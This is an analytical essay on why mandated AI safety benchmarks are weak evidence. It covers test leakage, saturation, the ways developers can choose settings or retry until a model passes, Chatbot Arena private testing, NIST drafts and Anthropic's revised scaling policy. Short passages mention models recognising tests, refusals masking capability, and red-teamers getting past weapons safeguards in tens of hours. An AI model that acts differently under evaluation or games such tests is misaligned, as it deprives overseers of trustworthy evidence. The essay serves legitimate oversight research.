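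The language model's sorting may also be unreliable. Experts labelled 597 of the questions to check it, and the model's labels matched theirs well. But a sample of that size probably contained few or no questions from the rarest categories, so the check provides little evidence of how well the model would recognise them. The model also put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly as many under hallucination. Those counts seem to reflect a quirk of the sorting more than the content of the exam.

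Developers also have evaluations outside these benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo run specialised and often confidential tests, but answer that these are not part of standardised public accountability. This is a fair point about what the public can check, but signatories to the Code must report their evaluations to the AI Office, whether or not they publish them. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer that submitted just these six benchmarks would have almost no evidence about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. It doesn't show whether developers test for these risks in other ways.

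### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks lose value once their questions get into the training data. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A model that answers 80% of unfamiliar questions acceptably, but has memorised good answers to half of the test, will score

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%,

which is the pass mark of China's content test. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes such leaks more likely. Prandi and colleagues cite a study that found signs of memorised test questions in many leading models, though for mathematics rather than safety.

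A benchmark can also become saturated when nearly all models do so well that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median. In other cases, the scores still vary but no longer measure the same thing. ANLI, a reading test, consists of questions chosen because they fooled the leading models of their day. By 2024, its correlation with general capability was 0.82, so according to Ren and colleagues, it may once have measured resistance to tricky wording but had become another measure of general capability.

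Saturation makes a pass almost worthless as evidence. Take a regulator who thinks that one model in ten has a serious flaw. If 99% of sound models and 97% of flawed ones pass a test, then the chance that a model is flawed after it passes is

(0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.8%,

hardly less than the 10% the regulator started with.

Ideas of harm change as well. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, released in 2019, was too weak to help anyone design a weapon, whereas GPT-5 might be able to. People writing tests for the older model had no reason to check for this. Similarly, a list of offensive requests reveals little about an agent. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a discussion paper without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that tool use turns small errors of interpretation into actions that may be hard to reverse. Even at a given time, people disagree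 about what is harmful. Yu and colleagues cite research in which demographic groups rated the same scenarios in systematically different ways, so an official answer key has to favour some views over others.

When a benchmark stops being useful, researchers can drop it, but a test named in a rule stays in use until officials amend the rule. Companies that already pass have little reason to ask for a harder test, and results from a new test can't be compared with those from earlier years. No known study has tracked how long required tests stay in force after they stop being useful, so this is an inference from how rules change. Updating the questions, as China's standard requires, helps only partly, because new questions about the same 31 risks will not cover a risk missing from the list.

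### What a crude test is still good for

Failing a worn-out test is much more informative than passing it. In the regulator's example, 3% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones fail. A failure therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.03) / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 25%.

A cheap test that almost every model passes can be worth keeping to catch gross failures, as long as nobody treats a pass as reassurance. A failure on such a test is a good reason to examine the model more closely, starting with whether the test was marked correctly.

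Some tests are also easier to defend when used in pairs. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. The two kinds of test measure different things, which supports the Chinese standard's use of both.

A common test lets outsiders compare companies only if the questions, instructions and marking are the same. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, and found an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where differences in the instructions probably changed the format of the answers. Only three models were in both projects, so these figures are rough. AILuminate is standardized in this way, but companies write their own questions for China's content test, so two scores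 of 93% may not be comparable.

Benchmarks also take little computing time, so a developer can check every new version of a model for signs that it has become worse. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run them regularly while they are still building a model. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end chips to test 53 models on 56 benchmarks, or around 20 minutes per model and benchmark. The real average is higher, because the closed models presumably ran on their developers' own machines. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reduced the number of questions on some safety benchmarks about a hundredfold by choosing each question according to the model's earlier answers, though a shorter test that reproduces the full benchmark's scores also reproduces its flaws.

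The table shows how far the criticisms affect different uses of a benchmark score.

| Use | Does it survive? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a model that fails badly | Yes | A check that the marking is right |
| Checking a new version against the last one | Mostly | Unleaked questions, the same procedure and a difference larger than chance |
| Comparing companies | Sometimes | The same test for all, on one narrow kind of behaviour |
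| Showing that safety work succeeded | Not by itself | A comparison between models of similar capability |
| Estimating harm to the public | No | Data on how often people make the requests and how serious the failures are |
| Showing that a model is safe to release | No | Evidence about determined attackers and about risks outside the test |

Laws usually set pass marks for the last of these uses, where benchmarks are weakest. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report how strongly it correlates with capability. A regulator could ask for that figure every year and replace a test once nearly every model passes it. The EU's Code of Practice may have a similar effect without naming any test, because signatories would struggle to defend a saturated benchmark as state of the art.

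## How a required test is designed and passed

When outsiders require a safety test, the developer often makes most of the decisions about how to run and score it. It may choose the test, the version of the model, whether the product's safeguards stay on, how hard testers push the model, who marks the answers, what counts as a pass and how many times to try.

The result a developer hopes for depends on the kind of test. In a behaviour test, such as China's content test, a high share of acceptable answers is the good result. In a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack, a low score is the good result. This reverses the usual incentive to try for a high score, because a tester who makes little effort gets the reassuring result. Claims about which result a developer would favour are mostly inferences from these incentives,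 since few people outside the companies see how they make their testing choices.

### Which test, which model, which safeguards

A developer that wants to pass a behaviour test would prefer a familiar benchmark of openly harmful requests, because models have learned to refuse those. Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, built a less familiar benchmark, DualChem, with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Its 600 questions could come from an honest chemist or a dangerous one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which usually answered even when they had recognised the possible misuse. This doesn't prove that the models are unsafe, because many of the questions have legitimate uses and answering them is often right,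 but a benchmark of openly harmful requests would not have revealed the behaviour.

For a dangerous-capability test, the same developer would prefer tasks so hard that every current model fails them. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote this guidance for outside evaluators. It covers automated capability tests, not red-teaming, but much of its advice applies to any benchmark.

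The developer also has many versions of a model to choose from. It would submit the most cautious one for a behaviour test, and an early one whose training is unfinished for a dangerous-capability test. A finished model can also perform differently depending on which provider runs it. Some providers store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can make it less capable. So the network asks evaluators to record which provider they used and to check that early results roughly match published scores.

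That check could be especially useful for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that benefits from a low score on the required test still wants to advertise a capable model. If a company advertises excellent chemistry scores but reports that its model does very poorly at hazardous chemistry, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

Leaving the safeguards on helps the developer in both kinds of test. In a behaviour test, a filter catches bad answers, which is fair if customers always get the filter too. In a dangerous-capability test, a refusal can look like inability. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hazardous tasks but refuses half of them. It scores about 30%, although an attacker who got around the refusals could use it to solve 60%.

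Developers don't always choose the easiest test. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they frequently give the NIST centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. These tests are voluntary, and the companies involved may care more about the results than a company that only wants a certificate.

### How hard to push the model

Elicitation can distort a result in either direction. A developer that wants a high score can rewrite its instructions to the model until the answers to the test questions improve, then report the score on those same questions. Part of the improvement will not carry over to other questions. The network calls adjusting and testing on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, adjusting the instructions on 70–80% of the set,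 and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for a final test.

A developer that wants a low score can skip adjusting the test setup, for example by using the first instructions someone wrote and giving the model little time to reason. Default settings are reasonable for estimating what an ordinary user will see but poor for estimating what a patient attacker could achieve, so a reader needs to know which of the two the test was for.

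### Who marks the answers, and what counts as a pass

A lenient marker can let a model pass a behaviour test it should fail. Suppose 150 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, so its true score is 85%. If the marking software misses 40% of the harmful answers, it counts only 90 and reports a score of 91%. In a dangerous-capability test, strict marking helps the developer because a model that fails the tasks appears safer. A strict marker might fail a recipe for poison over one wrong temperature, even if a competent chemist could correct it. The network advises evaluators to compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample and to consider using several markers.

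If the rule doesn't fix the pass mark, the developer will want to set one that its model already reaches. The way a tester combines the answers can matter as much as the number. Take a model that gives a harmful answer to any question one time in ten, and a tester who asks every question ten times:

- If the tester averages all the answers, 90% are acceptable.
- If the majority of the ten answers decides, almost every question counts as safe.
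- If one harmful answer is enough to fail a question, only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the questions count as safe.

An average is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, while the strictest rule is better for assessing the risk from an attacker who keeps asking. A developer under pressure to pass has an incentive to call the average the standard method.

### How many attempts

A model can also pass by luck. Suppose 88% of a model's answers are acceptable and it needs 90% on 1,000 questions drawn at random from a very large pool. The chance of getting at least 900 acceptable answers follows from the binomial formula:

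P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(1000−k), for k from 900 to 1,000, ≈ 2.7%.

If the developer can draw ten independent sets of questions and submit the best result, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0266)^10 ≈ 24%.

Luck affects scores more on shorter tests. The table includes a 250-question test because a tester who starts with 1,000 questions and sets aside three quarters for adjusting the instructions has about 250 left.

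| Questions in the test | One attempt | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 250 | 19% | 47% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 8% | 24% |

On a 100-question test, a developer that gets ten attempts, each with new questions, is almost certain to pass with a model that should fail. The odds are the same if it keeps the same questions and submits ten slightly different versions of the model that are equally good.

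Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence for the regulator. A model with 92% acceptable answers passes the 1,000-question test about 99% of the time. That makes it about 37 times as likely to pass as the 88% model if each is allowed one attempt, but only about four times as likely if each can submit the best of ten.

Luck matters less if all the draws come from the same small bank. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 240 that the model always answers badly, a random half of the bank contains at most 100 of them only about 0.4% of the time, and at least one of ten such halves does about 4% of the time. Executive Gov reports that NIST's publication AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between a model's score on a fixed set of questions and its expected score on similar ones. A rule with a pass mark should specify which score it applies to.

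Banning second attempts would be unfair to the developers of some good models. The model with 92% acceptable answers fails a 100-question test about 18% of the time, and its developer could reasonably ask for another try. The regulator can allow one without rewarding luck by averaging the scores from all attempts. Over ten sets of 1,000 questions, the 88% model's chance of averaging at least 90% is less than one in a million.

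### What happens to the work nobody measures

If a developer passes a test by luck, the only harm to the public is a misleading certificate. Rewarding the score can do more harm if it draws staff away from better safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employers, including why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to incentive pay. Their explanation is that people have several tasks, and rewarding the measurable one takes attention from the rest. For example, a teacher paid by exam results may stop teaching material that isn't on the exam.

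A simple version for a safety team needs two lines:

score = weeks spent on the required test

real safety = weeks spent on the required test + 3 × weeks spent on other safety work

This example assumes that a week of preparing for listed questions adds one point to both the test score and real safety, while a week of looking for unknown weaknesses adds three points to real safety alone. If a team spends four weeks on the test and six looking for unknown weaknesses, its score is 4 and its real safety is 4 + 18 = 22. Then a large customer makes the score a condition of sale. The company adds two weeks of staff time to the test and moves three weeks to it from the search for weaknesses. The team now spends nine weeks on the test and three on the search, so the score rises to 9 but real safety falls to 9 + 9 = 18.

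In general, the reward lowers real safety if

extra weeks × value of a test week < diverted weeks × (value of an other week − value of a test week).

Here that is 2 × 1 < 3 × 2. If the customer's demand had added eight weeks instead of two, real safety would have risen to 24. It would also have risen if the required test had been the more valuable work, because every diverted week would have been a gain.

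The effect therefore differs between developers. Even a mediocre test can only add to the safety work of a company that did none before, while a company already looking hard for unlisted dangers could lose the most of that work. A pass mark does less damage than a ranking because the team can return to its other work once the AI system passes. Another remedy that follows from the theoretical model is to have one group prepare for the required test and a separately staffed group, with no score to reach, look for everything else. Nobody appears to have measured how safety teams' hours shift when a test becomes required, so the size of the effect in AI companies is unknown.

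### Many private tries on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of AI developers making repeated attempts at a test comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that measures users' preferences rather than safety. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

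The researchers found that some providers tested many unnamed versions at once and did not have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They saw no private models from academic laboratories.

They also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the Elo scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55%.

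The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that their policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many versions as the system can handle. They point out that the uncertainty ranges for the identical copies' scores overlap, so there is no sign of a real difference. They estimate that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote.

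The overlap doesn't answer the main criticism, because everyone agrees that identical copies are equally good, and a provider that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. But the operators have the better case on the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. As a rough check, the real scores' range of about 20 points either way implies a typical error of about 10. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, though new votes would reduce that.

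A provider can gain more by entering versions that really differ and keeping the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good leaderboard should help companies find their best model. Both sides have interests to protect, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena is defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. When they raised its share of the training mix from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model and does not represent the live site. This objection matters less for safety tests, because many of them are also fixed lists marked by a language model. The experiment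 fairly demonstrates that training towards such a list can raise a model's score much more than its general quality.

The evidence from private testing on Chatbot Arena applies less directly to required safety tests. It shows that large developers will enter many versions when a score matters to them and the rules allow it, but there is no comparable count for a required safety test. Every extra point helps on a leaderboard, but a developer whose model comfortably exceeds a pass mark has no reason to try 27 versions. For a model near the mark, though, a safety test may be easier to exploit than the leaderboard. A certificate based on one lucky result stands until the next test, whereas Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes, which gradually removes the effect of luck.

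### Hidden and fresh questions

The most common defence is to keep the questions secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts. DualChem's makers also withhold its questions because, as Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale sells tests with withheld questions, but the studies of leaked benchmarks support his claim. In July 2026 NIST started a broader programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the agency warned against reading too much into the early results.

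Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing begins, because a tester usually sends them to a model running on the developer's own computers, where the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues note that companies that run their own models this way receive every prompt the Arena sends them. A hidden question may therefore be safe to use only once, unless the test runs on computers the developer cannot monitor.

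NIST's draft guidance also recommends canary strings, according to dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026). A canary string is a unique sequence of characters placed in a test's files. If a model can reproduce it, the files were probably in the model's training data. Canary strings work well against accidental training on a test, but a developer that trains on the questions deliberately can delete the string first.

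New questions solve the problem of models memorising old ones, but they make scores harder to compare over time. A fall from 93% to 91% might only mean that the new questions are harder. A tester can find out whether the questions are harder or the model is worse by also giving the new questions to last year's model. Neither secrecy nor new questions stop a developer from choosing a cautious version of its model for the test or from taking the test ten times. A pass is also weaker evidence because models are getting better at recognising tests.

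### Settings fixed in advance

Preregistration addresses the choices that secrecy leaves open by having the evaluator write down the plan before seeing any results. The network describes a thorough form of this, in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the reports, before they gain access to the model. For a required test, the plan would need to specify the model version, the safeguards, the marking method, the pass mark, the number of attempts and what happens after a failure.

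Someone other than the developer has to hold the test plan. Otherwise, the developer can run the test privately, find settings that pass and then register those. An outside registry cannot detect every private run, but it can prevent a company from changing the pass mark after an official result.

Fixing everything in the plan also conflicts with good elicitation, which depends on trial and error. The plan can instead fix the procedure and the budget: how many hours the testers will spend, which questions they may practise on and when they must stop. According to dcod.ch, NIST's draft gives the example of limiting an AI agent to 500,000 weighted tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads or writes). Giving agents the same limit makes it fairer to compare them, but in a dangerous-capability test it can also hide what an attacker with more money could do. A low score at one budget is therefore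 weak evidence of what an agent can do unless the tester shows that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows.

### NIST's draft on benchmark practice

NIST AI 800-2 is the most prominent attempt to set common rules for running benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark for a stated objective, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by the start of December, but the international network has already based its own guidance on the draft. NIST released a later draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much better people can do something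 with a model's help.

AI 800-2 is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who want a correct answer. It helps them avoid mistakes such as using an unsuitable benchmark or ignoring random variation. A developer that only wants to pass can follow much of the advice and still choose a benchmark that favours it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organisation, asked NIST to address evaluations for certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that another NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This helps companies that want to understand their own products, but it also gives those looking for an easy test more options.

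The guidance could have more effect through the people who ask for tests. A bank that buys Pellworth's assistant can require the company by contract to report its settings, any versions it tried and discarded, and every attempt. EU regulators could ask for similar details because, as the network notes, the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions. Pellworth could still lie about the number of attempts, but a company that nobody asks can leave the number out without lying or breaking the rules.

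## How required results affect a company's own decisions

People who build AI products report that a bad test score is more likely to stop a model than a good score is to get one launched. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks, of whom eight worked on products, eight in research and three on policy. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist on a product team described late nights when a score fell shortly before a release and the team had to find the mistake or switch to another version of the model.

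By contrast, a software developer in the same study had seen colleagues make small code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide not to, for that reason.

It makes sense to take failures more seriously than passes, because a pass means little when nearly every model passes. Product staff also often compare a new version's score with the previous version's, and a sudden drop may mean that something broke. One engineer likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. A required pass mark uses the score in the way these staff distrust. The scientist who described the late nights said he gets "very nervous" when colleagues cite a benchmark as evidence that a model is ready to launch.

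Some product teams built their own tests. One scientist's team needed one because no public benchmark matched the company's definition of safe behaviour. At another company, staff checked answers by hand because the improvements they wanted were often too subtle for automatic scoring to detect.

Li and colleagues heard similar things when they interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The participants in industry used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback to evaluate the safety of deployed systems, rather than published benchmarks, and said that the company needed these evaluations for important decisions. One participant saw no clear consequence of a good or bad benchmark score, except that it lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". Another feared that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety, but also thought that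 they could help hold developers to account and put government rules into practice.

Both samples are small, and both teams recruited partly through their own networks. Hardy and colleagues also included people outside AI companies, such as a nurse and a venture capitalist, and did their interviews before the European and Californian testing duties applied. Neither team asked directly about tests that a company runs for a regulator or customer. The interviews are good evidence that some product staff distrust public benchmarks as a basis for release, but they don't show what those staff do when an outsider requires a test.

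### Six possible effects

A required test can affect a developer in at least six ways, and the same test may have several of these effects at once:

- The company files the result and changes nothing.
- It runs one set of tests for outsiders and another for its own decisions.
- Staff spend time on the test that they would have spent on other safety work.
- A pass makes managers feel safer than they should.
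- A bad result stops or delays a release.
- The company learns to do safety work that it would not otherwise have done.

Anthropic has given the most detailed first-hand account of several of these effects, although it imposed the requirement on itself. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If Anthropic could not have the safeguards ready in time, it committed to pausing development and release. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund describe this change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

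*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy, but he speaks for himself and not for the company. He had worked out the idea of such policies with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

### No effect, or a second set of tests

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy probably has little or no effect at a company that adopted it only to look good. Such a company would probably abandon the policy once it became expensive. A company can't abandon a law as easily, but a law may also have little effect because, according to Karnofsky, it is much easier for regulators to require what developers already do than to require something new. A company that already runs a required test only has to send in the results. The rule may still matter later,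 if the company would otherwise have stopped testing.

No known study documents a developer filing a required safety result and then ignoring it. Such a study would be hard to do, because a company that changes nothing may simply have had a good result that required no changes.

There is more evidence that companies run a second set of tests, though it comes from voluntary benchmarks. The practice is older than modern AI. Hardy and colleagues cite an account of computer benchmarking from the 1980s in which public bodies needed standard tests to compare suppliers fairly, while private firms cared more about profit and might choose cheaper, less rigorous methods. In AI safety, the private tests may be the better ones. A developer that runs a poor required test and a good private one loses only the money it spent on the poor test, but the regulator sees the worse evidence.

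Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two documents could still rely on the same tests.

### What Anthropic's staff worked on and what they neglected

The clearest benefit Karnofsky reports is better protection against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized filters for such requests largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

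Teams that hadn't built the filters had to fit them into the company's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling the model used the filters too. Many people on these teams were busy with other work and had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the company had announced publicly.

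It is less clear how much this improved safety. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, estimated that about ten hours of effort will get past the safeguards of almost any model, which is a small obstacle for someone willing to spend months on a weapon. Another commenter objected that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which those safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind the example agreed, but added that the team later got past the biological safeguards too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal justified all the effort.

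The policy also set a security standard, which Karnofsky thinks had a drawback. Staff concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), especially limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. He worries that they neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of multitask work would predict this neglect. However, Karnofsky gives no figures for staff time and is judging the choice in hindsight.

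Anthropic's policy required the company to build safeguards, not just to pass a test. A test required by outsiders may affect a company's decisions less. If the company only has to report a score, it can do so without building any safeguards, and it may need fewer people for the work.

### False reassurance

No known investigation has traced an AI accident to managers who trusted a required test. So far, the idea that required tests falsely reassure AI developers is based on fears about what might happen, such as the benchmark developer's remark about a false sense of safety.

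A well-documented example comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its analysis with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case missed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot air duct, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely cause of the fire. He thought the safety case had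 been the best chance to prevent the accident.

Haddon-Cave's review describes how careless safety cases can do harm. He studied one aircraft because it had crashed, so the review can't show how often such harm occurs. At Pellworth, passing the public agency's list of 500 requests will not reassure the engineers who distrust it. But it might reassure a director who sees only the word "passed", and who might then refuse the engineers' request for another month of red-teaming. False reassurance is therefore most likely when the people who know the test's weaknesses don't decide on the release.

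### When a finding is expensive

Under Anthropic's old policy, the company's own finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to take very burdensome measures. Karnofsky worried most about two future thresholds: CBRN-4, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, which concerned models that could dramatically speed up AI development. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers by the time its models reached these thresholds.

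Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security so soon without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore greatly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked these capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

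A small calculation shows how such pressure can work on a company that considers only money. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million in fines, lawsuits and customers if it denied that a model had crossed a threshold and turned out to be wrong. Suppose also that declaring the threshold crossed would avoid this loss. Then declaring pays if

chance that the model has crossed × loss from a wrong denial > cost of declaring.

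If the chance is 30%, the left side is $150 million, so the developer declares the threshold crossed when the policy requires only new filters that cost $25 million. It would do so at any chance above 5%. If the policy requires a pause that costs $400 million, the developer stays silent unless the chance exceeds 80%. If the pause costs more than $500 million, the developer stays silent even if the chance is 100%. A stricter consequence can therefore leave outsiders with less information about the same model.

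This pressure has more influence when the evidence is uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. A company in it can often defend a finding of either low or high risk, and will be tempted to choose the one that costs it less.

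Anthropic's May 2025 decision is also evidence against complete cynicism, because the company accepted extra work and inconvenience for its customers without proof of danger. It could do so because the safeguards were demanding but achievable. Karnofsky concludes that a requirement works best when it is ambitious and the company can meet it.

### The dispute over version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, the company kept the safeguards it already had, but moved protection against state-backed theft to the recommendations. It also merged two thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic no longer has to explain in writing how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model can do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers.

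Critics describe the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, once told a critic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing the policy's text, not ruling out changes to it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes the company harder to trust and coordinate with in future.

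Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, concedes that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part. The critics therefore seem right about the impression Anthropic gave.

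Even Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They accept that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They also see a flaw in keeping the pause commitment and relying on the escape clause, because Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot.

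A commenter on Karnofsky's post drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if the threat of a pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments, that should cast doubt on its ability to govern itself. Instead, she said, the company chose to remove the threat. Karnofsky answered that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. Chris Painter of METR was concerned that danger might now rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

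Karnofsky also has a financial interest in Anthropic. He works there, and one commenter pointed out that he stands to become very rich through his marriage if the company sells shares to the public. That interest makes his admission that the company felt pressure to deny dangerous capabilities more credible, because the admission does not flatter Anthropic. His conclusion that the company should drop the pause deserves more caution, because a pause would have cost it a great deal.

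Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a finding of serious risk no longer forces the company to stop. Anthropic therefore has less reason to slant its risk assessments, but such a finding now protects the public only if someone acts on it.

### What carries over to law

Anthropic wrote the requirement itself and could withdraw it, but a company can't repeal a law. A developer that dislikes the consequences of a legal threshold can lobby to change them, leave the market or keep finding that its models are below it. The incentive Karnofsky describes could therefore last longer under a law.

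The incentive to avoid finding a dangerous result applies most directly when the rules let developers decide for themselves whether a result is dangerous, as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice largely do. A company that promised an expensive response to such a result would have the same reason as Anthropic to avoid finding one. The legal penalty for finding one and doing nothing would give it another reason.

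Karnofsky opposes a pause by one company mainly because its competitors would carry on. A law that bound every company would ease this part of Anthropic's difficulty, because a company would lose fewer sales by stopping and so would lose less by reporting an honest finding. Such a law would not help against competitors in countries that don't have one.

Lawmakers can also change the other terms of the calculation. In the example with the $400 million pause, a fine that raised the loss from a wrong denial to $2 billion would lower the developer's limit from 80% to 20%. The fine works only if the authorities are likely to discover the denial. If they discovered only one in four wrong denials, the expected loss would fall back to $500 million. A law could also require a less expensive response first, such as filters or closer monitoring, and reserve a pause for stronger evidence. Or it could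 have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can backfire even if everyone obeys it and the regulator measures safety perfectly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with an economic model of two companies. A developer first builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

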